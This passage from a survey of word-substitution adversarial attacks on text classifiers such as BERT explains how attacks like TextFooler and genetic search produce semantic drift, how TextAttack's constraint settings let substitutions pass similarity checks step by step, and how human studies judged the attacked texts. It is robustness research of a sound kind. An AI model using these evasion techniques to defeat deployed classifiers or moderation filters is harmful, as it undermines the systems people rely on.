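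This thesaurus groups words loosely. It lists more than 100 words per entry on average, and its entry for "nature" includes both "universe" and "character". WordNet has a stricter standard for synonyms, and chains between opposites tend to be longer. In *Words with Attitude*, Kamps and Marx (2002) found that "good" and "bad" were four steps apart, "strong" and "weak" six, and "active" and "passive" twelve. A stricter source of substitutes can therefore slow drift without ruling it out.

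Kamps and Marx had hoped to measure how positive a word is by counting the synonym steps between it and "good", but found that similarity of meaning "waters down remarkably quick". "Noble" and "bad" are both four steps from "good", and "neat" is three steps from both "good" and "bad". An attacker therefore can't tell from the number of steps how much of the original meaning is left.

How many words are connected also depends on which links are counted. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2005) report that more than 99% of the words in WordNet belong to one connected group. But besides synonyms, they included links between opposites, between wholes and parts, and between general and specific terms. Kamps and colleagues found that with synonyms alone, three quarters of the adjectives lie outside the largest group.

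### The part played by words with several senses

The four-step chain from "good" to "bad" in WordNet runs through "sound", "heavy" and "big". It even works in a sentence:

| Step | Text | A sense the new word shares with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The baby is a good sleeper. | – |
| 1 | The baby is a sound sleeper. | Reliable, as in good or sound advice |
| 2 | The baby is a heavy sleeper. | Deep, as in sound or heavy sleep |
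| 3 | The baby is a big sleeper. | Doing a lot of something, as in a heavy or big spender |
| 4 | The baby is a bad sleeper. | Severe, as in a big or bad shock |

Each pair of neighbouring words in the chain shares a sense, but that sense changes at every step. "Heavy" is linked to the word before it because both can describe deep sleep, and to the word after it because both can describe excess. Kamps and colleagues suggest that "good" and "bad" are so close partly because both words have many uses. WordNet lists 25 senses of "good" and 14 of "bad".

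Motter and colleagues also attribute the short paths in their thesaurus to words with several senses. "Universe" and "character" have little in common, but "nature" connects them in two steps because it can mean either the physical world or someone's temperament.

Sigman and Cecchi (2002), in *Global organization of the lexicon*, separately measured how words with several senses affect the distance between meanings. They built a network of 66,025 noun meanings from WordNet, linking only general terms to specific ones, such as "tree" to "oak". The typical distance between two meanings was 11.9 steps. When they also linked meanings that share a word, such as the "board" that runs a company and the "board" made of wood, the distance fell to 7.4. Adding the same number of random links instead shortened it by about as much, so a word with several senses can be as effective a shortcut as a random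 link.

Attacks often choose synonyms that don't fit because they don't check which sense a word has in the sentence. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when the word means pushing for something, but "I highly urge it" makes no sense. A second substitution could then replace "urge" with one of its own neighbours, such as "press", which has even less to do with praising a film.

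Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that the WordNet-based attack PWWS had made in news items. They found that 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense of it. Most of the others were different forms of the same word. The exact shares are uncertain because a program identified the senses, and such programs make mistakes. PWWS replaces each word only once, so a wrong sense can enter at the first substitution.

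Substitutes chosen with counter-fitted vectors can still change the meaning. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. Another 1.55 were different forms of the word, and the remaining 27 or so were not listed as synonyms in WordNet. Some of these unlisted words may still be acceptable substitutes, and attacks usually filter the neighbours further.

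However, a minimum cosine similarity between word vectors is a poor filter for wrong-sense synonyms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, cosine similarity scored 0.98 at telling right-sense synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling them from wrong-sense synonyms. Such a filter would probably stop an attack from replacing "good" with "bad" directly, but it would be much less likely to stop the attack from replacing "heavy" with "big" as an intermediate step between the two.

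Jia and colleagues name repeated substitution as a cause of semantic drift in the genetic attack, but don't report how often it happens. A rough calculation suggests that short chains are common and long ones rare. If an attack makes 15 substitutions at random among 100 equally likely positions, the chance that it changes some position at least twice is about 67%, and at least three times about 4%. Both figures are higher for the genetic attack, which favours words with many neighbours, and for short texts, which have fewer positions. For most long reviews, though, the main risk is two loose substitutions at one position rather than a long chain from "good" to "bad".

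### Drift across positions

A text can also drift when each position changes only once and each new word is close to the original word. This happens because a sentence's meaning depends on how its words work together. In the following made-up example, a reviewer recommends a film for its gentle charm:

| Step | Substitution | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A simple film with quirky jokes and a leisurely pace. |
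| 1 | simple → basic | A basic film with quirky jokes and a leisurely pace. |
| 2 | quirky → odd | A basic film with odd jokes and a leisurely pace. |
| 3 | leisurely → slow | A basic film with odd jokes and a slow pace. |

Each replacement is a fair synonym of the original word but slightly less favourable. After one substitution, the sentence still reads as mild praise, because "quirky" and "leisurely" suggest that "basic" is not a complaint. After three, nothing favourable is left, and most readers would take the sentence as mild criticism. If a classifier now labels the text "negative", it is probably correct.

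The two kinds of drift therefore need different checks. Comparing "bad" with "good" would expose the problem in the sentence about the baby, but comparing each new word in the film review with the word it replaced would find nothing seriously wrong. A rule against replacing the same word more than once would stop the chain from "good" to "bad" but allow all three changes to the review.

The altered reviews that Jia and colleagues published show the same effect in real attacks. Their version of the genetic attack takes every substitute from the original word's set, so any drift comes from single replacements and the way they combine. These excerpts come from two reviews that fooled a convolutional network:

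| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| I can't wait till this comes out on DVD | I couldn't wait unless this comes out on DVD |
| a creepy guy that you just can't get past | a terrifying buddy that you only can't get last |

"Till" and "unless" can both introduce a condition, and "past" and "last" can both refer to earlier time. But "can't wait till" and "get past" are fixed expressions that break when one word is replaced. The meaning drifts here partly because the individual substitutes are poor and partly because these expressions are lost.

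A sentence can lose its meaning without changing the correct label. After the attack, the DVD review still describes the film as "one of my favourite movies", so a reader would probably still label the review positive. It would then count as a valid adversarial example for sentiment, even though some of its sentences no longer make sense.

Comparing whole texts with a sentence encoder might seem the obvious way to detect drift across positions. A simple encoder that averages the word vectors shows why this is difficult. If a text has $L$ words, and replacement $i$ moves its word's vector by $\delta_i$, the average moves by

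$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \delta_i .$$

Even if an attack replaces every word with a slightly less favourable one, the average moves no further than the largest single change $\delta_i$. If the changes go in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average moves even less.

Modern encoders do more than average word vectors, but Chiang and Lee found a similar weakness in the one that TextFooler uses. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten of the words it had changed, using a different type of substitute in each test. The similarity score fell slowly as they replaced more words. Even when they replaced ten of the original words with random common ones, the score averaged roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often accept texts with scores of about 0.85 or lower.

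Antonyms scored almost as high as synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. The encoder's scores depended mainly on how many words had changed, and much less on how the changes affected the meaning. The scores were even higher when Chiang and Lee compared whole news items instead of short passages around the replaced words, because the unchanged words made up a larger share of the text.

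## Rules that limit the chain and the change of meaning

Attacks usually combine several rules to limit drift, because each rule blocks only some of the ways a text can lose its meaning. Some rules limit how often a position can change or how many words can change in total. Others set a minimum for similarity or fluency and compare each candidate with a *reference text*, which can be the original or the latest altered version. The choice of reference text can matter as much as the threshold.

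### Comparing with the original or the latest text

In the attack library TextAttack, each check has its own switch, called compare_against_original. According to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, a check compares each candidate with the original text when the switch is on, and with the text from the previous step when it is off. An attack can therefore use the original for one check and the previous step's text for another.

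In the earlier chain from "a good sleeper" to "a bad sleeper", a word-similarity check with the switch off would compare "bad" only with "big", the word it replaces, and might accept it. With the switch on, the check would compare "bad" with the original word, "good", and probably reject it.

Jia and colleagues also objected that using the latest text makes it hard to define which texts the attacker can reach. As they describe the genetic attack, a word's neighbours and its language-model scores both depend on the text as altered so far, so one substitution can allow or rule out another.

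Suppose an attack starts from the sentence "They sell quick meals" and uses a language model to reject words that don't fit the context. If the attack replaces "quick" first, the model may reject "fast", because "fast meals" is an unusual phrase. If it first replaces "meals" with "food", "fast" passes because "fast food" is a common phrase. The order of substitutions can therefore determine whether the attack reaches "They sell fast food". That sentence is fluent but differs in meaning from the original, since a place that sells quick meals might serve only salads.

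In TextAttack's version of the genetic attack, the word-distance check and the language-model check both use the latest text, but the attack can't change the same position twice. Each word it replaces is therefore an original word, so measuring word distance from the latest text gives the same result as measuring it from the original text. For example, the distance from "quick" to "fast" is the same whether or not "meals" has changed. The language-model check still depends on earlier substitutions because it scores "fast" together with the words around it.

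Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by computing every substitution set from the original text. The words allowed at one position then don't depend on substitutions elsewhere, so the reachable texts are all the combinations of allowed words. This makes it possible to count these texts and to prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly.

Their language-model rule allows a substitute if it lowers the log-probability of the surrounding passage by no more than 5. The passage extends six words to either side of the substitute. With natural logarithms, a drop of 5 makes the passage about 148 times less probable, so the rule is fairly loose.

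The rule tests each substitute with all the other words unchanged, so it never tests substitutes together. If three substitutes in the same passage each lower the log-probability by 5 and the effects add up, the passage becomes more than 3 million times less probable. Checking each substitute against the latest version of the text can detect new words that clash with each other, but it allows the log-probability to fall by another 5 at every step. Limiting the total fall requires comparing the whole altered passage with the original.

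### What TextFooler's sentence check permits

Jin and colleagues defined an adversarial example by its similarity to the original text. In TextAttack's version of their attack, TextFooler, the sentence-similarity check instead compares each candidate with the latest version of the text, and only within a 15-word passage around the change.

The threshold is the result of a mistake. *Angular similarity* is $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors in radians, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for opposite directions. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the program that Jin and colleagues released left out the division by $\pi$. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore means

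$$1 - \theta \geq 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad \theta \leq 0.5 \text{ radians},$$

which is 28.6 degrees. With the division, the same threshold would have allowed 90 degrees, so the mistake made the check much stricter. TextAttack reproduces it by using the correct formula with a threshold of 0.841.

Because the check uses the latest text, each substitution can turn the passage's vector by another 28.6 degrees. The angle bound for chains of words also applies here, and the table shows the same worst and milder cases.

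| Substitutions in the passage | Largest possible angle | Cosine with the original, worst case | Cosine with the original, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6° | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 57.3° | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 85.9° | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 114.6° | −0.42 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 171.9° | −0.99 | 0.46 |

After seven substitutions, the vector could point in any direction. If the check compared the passage with the original instead, the angle between them could not exceed 28.6 degrees, however many words changed.

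The difference matters only when changes are close together. If two changes are more than 15 words apart, the passage around one doesn't include the other, so the latest version of that passage is still the original. Against BERT in 2019, TextFooler changed about one word in every 15 on IMDB and about three in every 15 on AG News. The AG News rate allows an angle of 86 degrees in the worst case.

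Chiang and Lee found that the encoder responds only weakly to substitutions, so real passages probably stay well below these limits. Using the original as the reference text would therefore close one loophole, but many changes of meaning would still pass.

TextAttack's version of the check skips texts shorter than 15 words, including a typical SNLI hypothesis, which has nine words. Only the rules about individual words apply to these texts.

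The attack BAE uses the same encoder and also checks passages of 15 words, but TextAttack's version compares each passage with the original. Its threshold is 0.936, which was calculated from an angle of 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees), according to a comment in the code. That calculation gives an angular similarity, but the code sets the measure to "cosine", so the threshold allows an angle of up to 20.6 degrees. The check therefore seems looser than intended. It is still stricter than TextFooler's, because the 20.6-degree limit applies to all the changes in the passage together.

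### How often one position can change

A ban on repeated substitution is the simplest way to prevent a chain like the one from "terrible" to "striking". It also prevents an attack from correcting a poor early choice. If "youngsters" works badly with later substitutions, the attack cannot replace it with "children" or restore "kids".

*Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019) introduced an improved genetic algorithm that can replace an already substituted word with another or restore the original. It allows up to five replacements at each position.

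TextAttack's version allows five replacements at each position and tracks how many are left. The attack picks positions in proportion to that number, so an unchanged position is five times as likely to be picked next as one with a single replacement left. When the attack joins the beginning of one text to the end of another, it copies the counts along with the words.

A limit of five steps can't guarantee that the new word is still a synonym of the original, although Wang and colleagues say it does. It limits the number of steps but not their combined length, and in WordNet "bad" is only four steps from "good".

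The distance limit doesn't prevent this either. In TextAttack's version, each new word must lie within 0.5 of the latest word, not the original. If this is a straight-line distance, each step could turn the vector by up to 29 degrees, and five steps could turn it by 145 degrees. But the setting's name, max_mse_dist, suggests a squared distance. In that case, each step could turn the vector by up to 41 degrees, and three steps could take it past 90 degrees.

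The limit of five changes per position rarely matters in a long text. The attack makes one substitution per text at the start and one in each of up to 20 rounds, so a position has at most 21 chances to change. If a text has 100 positions and each is equally likely to change every time, the chance that any of them changes more than five times is about 5 in a million. With nine positions, it is roughly 20%.

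Wang and colleagues compared their attack with the original genetic attack on networks typical of the time. The table shows accuracy after each attack, with the share of changed words in brackets.

| Target | Genetic attack | Improved genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.1% (9.3%) | 0.9% (6.4%) |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.6% (10.0%) | 0.9% (5.3%) |
| AG News, convolutional network | 24.1% (10.3%) | 21.5% (12.1%) |
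| AG News, LSTM | 43.8% (18.3%) | 40.0% (14.4%) |
| Yahoo Answers, convolutional network | 13.7% (12.4%) | 8.9% (6.4%) |
| Yahoo Answers, LSTM | 15.8% (12.5%) | 10.5% (7.9%) |

The improved attack left lower accuracy on every target and usually changed fewer words. It's unclear how much of this comes from allowing repeated changes at the same position, because the attack also starts by trying a substitution at every position and combines texts differently, and its published description includes no language-model check. The word counts also favour it, because a position that changes five times counts as one changed word.

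It is also uncertain whether the original genetic attack ever replaced the same word more than once. Jia and colleagues say it could, while Wang and colleagues say it chose only words it had not yet changed. OpenAttack, another attack library, has a version that passes the original text and the same list of neighbours to every substitution step, so any replacement comes from the original word's neighbours.

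If Alzantot and colleagues' program worked as Wang and colleagues describe, repeated substitution did not contribute to its 97% success rate on IMDB.

### How many words can change

A cap on the number of changed words limits drift across positions. If a text has $L$ positions with $s$ substitutes each, and the attacker can change at most $m$ of them, the number of reachable texts is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{L}{j}\, s^j .$$

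Each term is the number of ways to choose $j$ positions and a substitute for each. For ten words with eight substitutes each and a cap of two changes, the sum is $1 + 80 + 2{,}880 = 2{,}961$. Without the cap there would be $9^{10}$ texts, or about 3.5 billion.

A percentage has a very different effect on long texts from that of a fixed number:

| Length of text | Cap | Texts within the cap | Texts without a cap |
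|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 2 words | 2,961 | 3.5 billion |
| 200 words | 2 words | 1,275,201 | about $10^{191}$ |
| 200 words | 20%, or 40 words | about $3 \times 10^{78}$ | about $10^{191}$ |

A computer can test all 1.3 million versions of the 200-word text that differ from the original in at most two words. If up to 20% of the words can change, there are far too many versions to test, even though this cap rules out almost every possible version.

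Alzantot and colleagues capped the changes at 20% of the words on IMDB and 25% on SNLI. Under either cap, an attack on the earlier ten-word sentence "A simple film with quirky jokes and a leisurely pace" could make only two of the three changes that turned it into mild criticism, so some of the praise would remain. But if the sentence were part of a 100-word review, a 20% cap would allow all three changes and leave 17 more for the rest of the review.

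The cap gives every word the same weight, so replacing "movie" with "film" uses up as much of it as replacing "best" with "worst". It also doesn't limit how many times the same word can be replaced. The chain from "terrible" to "striking" changes one word in eleven, well below the 20% cap.

Caps also differ in when they apply. TextAttack's version of the genetic attack checks the cap when it substitutes a word, but not when it combines two texts. Suppose two 100-word texts each have 20 changed words, all at different positions. If the combined text takes each word at random from one of the two, it will have 20 changed words on average, but more than 20 about 44% of the time.

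In a label-only attack with a random start, the first misclassified text may already exceed a 20% cap on changed words. The attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, for example, changes up to 30% of the words at the start and undoes most of the changes later. Applying the cap at every step could stop the attack before it found a misclassified text. If the cap applied only to the finished texts, most of them would probably pass.

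More recent attacks often set tighter limits or reward smaller changes. The attack of Xu and colleagues (2024) can change only one word, and RL-ATTACK (2026) can change at most three. LBA has no separate limit after its random start, but its quality score rewards undoing changes.

Libraries sometimes add a cap on word changes that the original method didn't have. Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a substitute. TextAttack's version of their attack allows at most 20% of the words to change, so a classifier may look more robust than it would under the original rules.

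### Rules about words, grammar and fluency

Other rules restrict which substitutes can take a word's place. A review that Wang and colleagues published, which the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM, shows what a rule about parts of speech would catch:

| Original | Altered | Effect of a part-of-speech rule |
|---|---|---|
| plenty of humour | plenty of humorous | Blocks it, because an adjective replaces a noun |
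| an emotional ending | an emotional terminate | Blocks it, unless the rule lets verbs replace nouns |
| a warm and enjoyable experience | a tepid and enjoyable experience | Allows it, because both words are adjectives |

The classifier's answer changed from positive (99.9% confidence) to negative (88.2% confidence). TextAttack's version of TextFooler lets verbs and nouns replace each other, so its part-of-speech rule wouldn't block "terminate". The change from "warm" to "tepid" is the most serious of the three because it turns praise into a complaint, but it's the only one that is grammatical. A part-of-speech rule therefore protects a text's grammar much better than its meaning.

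Many attacks also have a list of words they can't change. TextFooler's list includes "not", "never" and "nobody", so it can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of them. But the list doesn't include "hardly" or "rarely", so an attack could still replace "hardly" in "hardly worth watching" if it found a substitute that passed the other checks.

A fluency rule can rank the candidates or set a threshold. The genetic attack ranks them and keeps the four that a language model scores highest, even if all of the word's neighbours fit the sentence badly. Jia and colleagues use a threshold, which can reject every candidate and leave the word unchanged. The best threshold also depends on the text, because a slightly unusual word lowers the probability of a plain sentence more than that of a sentence full of rare words.

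Word similarity is harder to measure when an attack does more than swap words. TextAttack's word-distance check works only when an edit replaces one word with another, because it needs two words to compare. If the edit is an insertion, the library skips this check. An attack that mixes substitutions with insertions could therefore meet a strict word-similarity rule even though the rule was never applied to the inserted words.

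Attacks that alter letters have a similar problem, because a misspelt word usually has no vector. The TextBugger attack's edits include inserting, deleting and swapping letters, and TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists sentence similarity as its only constraint. The sentence encoder is then the only check on whether the attack preserves meaning.

A stricter threshold for word similarity reduces drift but soon leaves very few possible substitutes, as the tests with a minimum cosine of 0.9 showed. For years, researchers mostly set these thresholds by judgement. Thresholds based on human ratings came later.

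### The settings side by side

The table compares the rules of the main attacks. The settings for the genetic attacks and TextFooler come from TextAttack's versions, which sometimes differ from the original papers.

| Attack | Reference text | Limits on changes | Rules about similarity and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Latest | Once per position; 20% of words | Eight neighbours within distance 0.5; the language model's top four |
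| Genetic attack of Jia and colleagues (2019) | Original | Once per position; 20% of words | Eight neighbours within distance 0.5; log-probability falls by at most 5 |
| Improved genetic algorithm (2019) | Latest | Five times per position; 20% of words | Up to 50 neighbours within distance 0.5; no fluency rule |
| TextFooler (2019) | Latest | Once per position; no cap on words | Word cosine of at least 0.5; same part of speech, or noun for verb; passage within 28.6° |
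| Label-only attack of Maheshwary and colleagues (2020) | Original | Repeats allowed; starts with up to 30% of words | Up to 50 neighbours with the same part of speech; as similar as possible to the original |
| Single-word attack of Xu and colleagues (2024) | Original | One word | Sentence similarity above 0.8; the new word need not be a synonym |
| PivotAttack (2026) | Original | A cap on the share of words | Counter-fitted neighbours; picks the candidate most similar to the original |
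| LBA (2026) | Original | Repeats allowed; only positions changed at the start | Synonyms; similarity, grammar and fluency count towards a score |
| RL-ATTACK (2026) | None | Three words | No grammar rule; similarity had zero weight in the entailment tests |

The same threshold can have different effects in different rows. Limiting a new word's distance from the word it replaces is the same as limiting its distance from the original word if each position changes only once, but not if a position can change five times. A sentence similarity of 0.8 is also much easier to reach in a long review than in a short sentence.

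The newer attacks show no clear trend towards stricter rules. PivotAttack and LBA are designed to keep the finished text close to the original, while RL-ATTACK drops most restrictions on meaning and grammar. LBA's score also lets one quality make up for another, so a text with poor grammar can score well if the attack has undone enough changes. Such a text would fail if grammar and similarity each had a separate minimum.

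### Why success rates depend on the rules

The comparisons of search methods showed that an attack's success rate depends on its constraints as well as its search method. For example, when Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, beam search succeeded more than four times as often on short film reviews.

Even one rule can change the comparison between attacks. The shares of one-word successes that Xu and colleagues reported for BERT make it possible to estimate what would remain under a cap of one change:

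| Attack | AG News, reported | AG News, one change | MR, reported | MR, one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 35.6% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% |

On AG News, TextFooler's success rate is more than three times BAE's when each attack follows its own rules, but only 1.6 times BAE's when each is limited to one change. CLARE's rate is 1.3 times TextFooler's under the attacks' own rules and nearly three times with one change. The one-change estimates are slightly low, because an attack designed for that limit could test other positions after its first choice failed.

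TextFooler accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack's distance limit corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.75 if the distance is squared, or 0.875 if it isn't. When the two attacks are compared, a higher success rate for TextFooler could therefore come from its looser rule.

Yoo and colleagues compared a genetic search with the ranked pass that TextFooler uses, giving both the same rules and attacking BERT on Yelp. The genetic search did better with counter-fitted vectors and WordNet, while the ranked pass did slightly better with HowNet.

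To hold the rules constant, researchers must know which rules earlier attacks used. Morris and colleagues list several obstacles to fair comparison, including missing source code, small details left out of papers, and differences in the texts and models that researchers attack. The TextFooler paper, for example, gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the released code and their own tests that the real value was 0.5. A researcher who rebuilt the attack from the paper alone would limit each substitution to an angle of 46 degrees instead of 60, and would probably report a lower success rate for what looked like the same attack.

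## Whether human readers still find the same meaning

The thresholds in these rules stand in for human judgement, so checking them requires human readers. The first studies were encouraging. Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 film reviews that the genetic attack had altered, and 92.3% of the answers gave the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Their average rating was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues called a small difference, although the middle of the scale is 2.5.

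Jin and colleagues reported better results for TextFooler. Human judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for 100 short film reviews and 0.86 for 100 sentence pairs from SNLI.

### Why keeping the label is a weaker test

A sentiment classifier sorts all texts into two groups, so a text can change a great deal without changing groups. Readers who understood nothing would still guess the right label half the time. In one film review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase no longer makes sense, but the review still describes the film as "only partly satisfying", so most readers would still label it negative.

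Long reviews usually repeat their verdict, which also helps preserve the label when words are replaced. This may partly explain why volunteers recognized the original label more often in LBA's long reviews than in its short ones.

If a text's meaning stays the same, its correct label nearly always does too. Exceptions include classifying text as modern or early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

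### Asking about the meaning directly

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) are the exception. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, they also objected to how earlier studies worded their questions. People tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when one changed word alters the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4 (agree).

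Online workers gave ten answers for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below the passing score. On short film reviews, TextFooler averaged 3.37 out of 5, where Jin and colleagues had reported 0.91 out of 1. The new question probably explains much of the gap, but the two studies also attacked different models. Readers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

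Substituting a single word can remove a criticism. In one TextFooler example, a review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the attack replaced "hardly" with "just". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which is at least a defensible reading of the new sentence.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a program with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. The overall figure of 38% in the paper's summary matches TextFooler's average over five datasets, where results ranged from 20.1% on MNLI to 61.2% on Yelp.

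Some of the errors are rare in human writing. "A" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

Readers also judged whether film reviews were real or altered by a computer. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and mistakenly judged 19% of the real ones to be altered.

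### Thresholds based on readers' ratings

Morris and colleagues then used readers' ratings to set stricter rules for TextFooler. Based on ratings of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement. With that rule in place, they produced texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, because readers on average agreed that texts produced at that threshold kept their meaning. This threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's original one, which used a different sentence encoder. The new version also rejected any change that added an error LanguageTool could find.

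The search method stayed the same, but the success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The fall was at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Readers also found the new texts harder to spot, with 58.8% accuracy. The Yelp rating was still just below the required 4.

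Most of the fall in attack success came from the word threshold. Without it, the stricter attack succeeded on 52.9% of the short film reviews in MR, compared with 28.7% when only the sentence threshold was removed and 11.6% when only the grammar check was. Genetic search, a stronger search method, reached only 12.0% under the same strict rules, using more than 160 times as many queries.

Some of the remaining successful attacks are clearly valid. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's prediction, although no reader would take the new sentence as recommending the film.

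### Why unsuitable words pass the filters

Chiang and Lee traced the problem to the substitution sets. Only a fifth of the WordNet replacements they examined were synonyms in the right sense, and the share was even lower for the other sources of candidates. The table shows what an average set of 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors or BERT's predictions contained.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
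|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, but many words that fit would change its meaning. Chiang and Lee regard the last column as mostly unrelated words, but they didn't ask human readers to check.

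The filters then have to reject nearly everything, but they are poorly suited to this because word similarity barely separates the right sense of a word from the wrong one, and sentence encoders' outputs change little when a few words are replaced.

Raising the threshold for word similarity also favours changes of word ending, which often break the grammar. This happens because other forms of the original word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to score higher than true synonyms. Cosine similarity scored 0.43 at telling true synonyms from these forms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

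LanguageTool misses most such errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. So the strict version of TextFooler adds no errors that LanguageTool can detect, even though Chiang and Lee found that its replacements were often ungrammatical forms of the original word. Such errors are compatible with the high ratings for meaning, since "they recommends it" is wrong but easy to understand.

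### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to rate individual word replacements instead of finished texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, five online workers rated each of 100 replacements shown in a short passage, and ten workers rated each of another 100 word pairs without context. The paper doesn't give the total number of participants. Workers rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

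| Attack | Average rating in a passage | Rated above 5 | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in the text preserves the meaning. If $q$ is the share of replacements that do, and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

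$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i .$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so the calculated share of texts that keep their meaning is 24% with one change, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning comes from this calculation.

The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the share could also be higher if good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, because more texts would then contain only good ones. If $q$ is 0.24, the share of valid attacks among texts with two changes could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

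The ratings also depended on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things.

TextFooler compares each candidate with the latest version of the text. Hauser and colleagues also tested it with each candidate compared to the original instead, keeping the thresholds the same. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Much of the attack's success had therefore depended on moving away from the original in small steps that each passed the check. With minimum similarity scores of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

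### A larger survey of nine attacks

Most attack papers tested their texts on only a few readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that the TextFooler study used two participants and the BERT-Attack study used three. Their own survey had 378 participants and covered over 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some of them unaltered. The altered reviews came from attacks on DistilBERT.

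Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The paper emphasizes that readers would put 28% of altered texts in a different class, but participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of that 28%.

Participants rated how well the meaning survived on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The results varied widely between attacks. The table includes a 2018 greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues.

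| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack of Jia and colleagues | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
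| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

For the top four attacks, readers' share of correct labels didn't differ significantly from their share on the original texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing. Both attacks take their replacement words from masked language models, and readers suspected their texts less often than those of most other attacks. This suggests that the new words often fitted the sentence well but changed its meaning.

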